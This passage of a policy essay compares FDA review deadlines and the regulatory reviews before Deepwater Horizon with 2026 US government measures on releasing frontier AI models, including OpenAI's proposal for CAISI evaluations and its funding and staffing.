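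Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so the first estimate was very imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to nearly 28. FDA officials also disputed the data, writing to the journal that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter's team corrected its data but defended its conclusion. In 2012 he and other colleagues published a fuller analysis, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

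Both studies were observational, and the FDA may have needed most of the available time for the drugs it approved just before the deadline because they were harder to judge. But hard-to-judge drugs should also be common among those approved after the deadline, so difficulty alone does not easily explain why the problems were concentrated just before it.

If Carpenter is right, refusing permission by default is not enough to protect a review from haste. Missing a review-time target would not have put any drug on the market, yet the targets still seem to have affected the FDA's decisions. Refusing a drug also takes work, because reviewers have to justify the refusal to the company.

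### Four stages before Deepwater Horizon

A regulator can also meet every deadline even if no one has done the assessment that matters. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil flowed from BP's Macondo well for 87 days.

American law divides offshore oil development into four stages and requires an environmental review before the government's decision at each. A later review can rely on an earlier one instead of repeating it, which is called tiering. An agency can also apply a categorical exclusion, which exempts from detailed review a type of activity that normally does little harm. The table draws on the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010), a White House review of the agency that regulated offshore drilling (MMS).

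| Stage | Review | Analysis of oil spills |
|---|---|---|
| National five-year leasing programme | Full impact statement, April 2007 | General effects of oil |
| Lease sale | Full impact statement, April 2007, and a shorter assessment that October | Spills of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels; the assessment added nothing new |
| BP's exploration plan and drilling permits | Categorical exclusions, 2009–2010 | None |
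| Development and production | Not reached | None |

At the third stage, MMS staff checked whether drilling would damage shipwrecks or marine sanctuaries. They did not analyse a blowout, because the agency had already considered spills when it planned the lease sales. But those reviews covered a large part of the Gulf, and the agency could not have known then what BP would propose for this well.

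In its exploration plan, BP put the worst case at 162,000 barrels a day. At that rate, the well would pass the 10,000 barrels in the lease-sale analysis in about an hour and a half. The company said it was equipped to handle 300,000 barrels a day. A separate MMS office compared BP's two figures, but neither appeared in the agency's environmental reviews.

In its 2000 assessment of deepwater drilling, MMS warned that controlling a blowout could take up to 120 days. It recommended more research but concluded that no gap in knowledge was serious enough to delay decisions. It also proposed evaluating ways to prevent and contain spills, but none of the later reviews for Macondo took up this proposal.

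The exclusions dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was common. They did not cover "relatively untested deepwater" or unusual technology, but by 2009 companies had drilled thousands of deepwater wells in the Gulf. MMS also had at most 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, far too little time to prepare a full impact statement. BP needed several drilling permits as its plans changed, and the agency approved two of them on the day it received them, the second five days before the explosion.

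Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010) criticises the spill analysis at the first two stages as cursory and over-optimistic. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* notes that the agency used the exclusion at the first stage that involved drilling. Each decision had a review on file, but no review covered what would happen if this particular well blew out.

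A better environmental review might not have prevented the Macondo blowout. Investigators traced it to a failed cement seal and a misread pressure test, which a review would probably have missed. But reviewers could have asked how BP would close a well under 1,500 metres of water, which nobody had the equipment ready to do quickly. Approving exploration and production separately did not help, because the well was still exploratory.

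Afterwards, the Council on Environmental Quality recommended asking Congress to remove the 30-day limit, and the Department of the Interior restricted its use of exclusions while it reviewed them. More time helps only if someone uses it to study the site. A law could require this by listing the questions the agency must answer at each stage and barring it from issuing the permit until it has answered them.

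### AI releases in 2026

The American government intervened in several AI releases in 2026, but only one of its measures was legally binding.

| Measure | Binding? | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | No | The company may release the model |
| Export controls on Anthropic, 12 June | Yes | The restrictions continue |
| Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, June | No | The company may legally release the model |
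| White House accord, 29 September | No | The audits have no completion date |
| OpenAI's proposal, 2 June | Not law; it would make evaluation compulsory | The company may release the model without penalty |

A May draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days of early access instead of 30, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

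On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable and Mythos models. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence.

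Both claims were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

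The order also came after Anthropic had released the models, so it was more like a recall than a pre-release check. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. DW reported that it lifted the controls on both models the following week, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department often sends chip companies private letters of this kind about particular foreign customers, but an order this broad was unprecedented.

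Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said it preferred not to release models this way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the model, and OpenAI released it widely on 9 July.

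Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outcome as a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" after talks with the administration. The request may have made the release safer, but no rule set when the wait would end.

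The six companies promised to hire auditors in an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord also covers internal controls and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies can release models before the auditors report.

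### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would go further than any of these voluntary measures. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, then recommend changes. It could not block the release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

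CAISI would have a fixed period for each evaluation. If it ran out of time because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in her commentary on the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. The plan relies on publicity before a release and legal liability after it. She thinks this is workable for most risks, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

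She also objects that the deadline would make the system weakest when CAISI was busiest. She would instead match the agency's funding to the number of evaluations, or give it a time-limited extension when it falls behind. An extension would ensure that the public saw the findings before the release, but a developer could still ignore them, so the lack of a veto is the larger weakness.

OpenAI later wrote in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal testing could shift safety work towards preventing harm. Under its June plan, that shift would happen only if the developer chose to act on the test results.

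### Objections to a binding gate

OpenAI does not want a "single institutional gatekeeper". Khan agrees that keeping a government censor out of the process is valuable, but she considers the loss of any hard stop a serious drawback.

Some critics worry that a gate would protect the largest companies. Established developers can spread the cost of compliance over many products, while a start-up would face it when its first powerful model crossed the threshold. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, but Khan notes that OpenAI doesn't specify the threshold or who would pay.

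Large companies could also influence the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure whether AI is improving itself, using data that the developers supply. Khan warns that industry could then shape what counts as dangerous, even if the law were neutral. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. An evaluator without a veto would need these precautions just as much, because companies could still influence its tests, though they would have less reason to.

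Officials could abuse a veto too. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had already designated a supply-chain risk. But officials did not need a formal veto to act against Anthropic. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, calls for a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model, with standards that the government sets and enforces. A company could cite such rules when officials treated it unfairly.

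The First Amendment may limit how long a regulator can leave an application undecided. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. If courts treated AI models as speech, an agency that had not finished its review might have to persuade a judge to extend the wait, and it would need at least some evidence by then. This makes it legally risky to refuse permission indefinitely by default.

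Delay can also be dangerous, because a model that finds flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers. The order against Anthropic took Mythos 5 away from both. The June exemption partly addressed this by giving access first to organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure. A permanent scheme could do the same while a review continued, provided those organisations could keep the model secure.

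The objection with the most political weight is competition with China. In May, President Trump abandoned signing an earlier version of the executive order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). An analyst quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) thought American companies could adapt to narrow restrictions, but sweeping ones might push innovation abroad while China advanced.

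A short review before release would do a developer limited harm. If every model waits 30 days for review while its developer works on the next one, each release comes 30 days later than it otherwise would, but the delays do not add up. The developer loses a month of sales from each model and some customer feedback, but it can keep doing research. An open-ended review would be much more damaging, because a company could not plan around it.

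An American gate would not stop people from downloading a dangerous Chinese model. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier models that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, but this would protect only the government. The gate would do the most good while the most dangerous models were American, and less as foreign developers caught up.

### Enough staff to finish

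The FDA's experience suggests that more funding can shorten reviews. The fees introduced in 1992 paid for hundreds of extra staff, and the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees also made the agency depend on the industry it regulated and came with the targets that Carpenter criticised.

Khan estimates that a draft House bill on AI implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects computing to be a fairly small part of the cost, since testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Secure facilities for classified work would cost more, as would hiring experts whom AI companies also want. Faster hiring procedures, which OpenAI recommends, would not close the pay gap with those companies.

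The number of models is small enough for a government agency to handle. If five developers each submitted a model every three months, and one team took 30 days to evaluate each model, the agency would have 20 evaluations a year, or 600 days of work for one team. Two teams could keep up if the models arrived at even intervals.

Models often arrive close together. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6. If three models arrived at once, an agency with two testing teams would have to leave one waiting for a month. If models were approved by default after 30 days, that one could go on sale before anyone had begun to test it, and a developer could improve its chances of escaping review by submitting at a busy time. A third team would prevent this delay, but nearly half the agency's capacity would then be idle over the year. The spare staff could improve the tests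 or examine models that companies were using internally.

At $100 million a year, 20 evaluations would cost $5 million each. The FDA charges a similar amount, more than $4 million, to review a new drug with clinical data, so fees could plausibly cover the cost. The agency should receive the same fee whether or not it approves a model, and Congress should set the amount so that companies cannot bargain over it.

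Most people who can test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. Khan therefore wants rules that keep officials out of decisions about their former employers and make them wait before returning to industry. She also questions whether the government needs to create a market of private assessors for only about five frontier developers. Government staff could start sooner and would not depend on the developer for their pay. They would still need the developer's help, as they did during the GPT-5.6 tests, when OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

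A deadline should also start only when the agency has a complete application and the final version of the model. Otherwise a company could use up the time by sending documents late, or change the model after the tests. The agency would need the power to restart the clock, as Kelsey had, and companies would need a way to appeal if they thought the agency was stalling.

Congress can also fail to do its part, by setting a deadline and then cutting the budget. The drug-fee law partly guards against this, because the FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a set level. An AI law could similarly suspend the deadline in any year when Congress has not funded enough evaluators to meet it.
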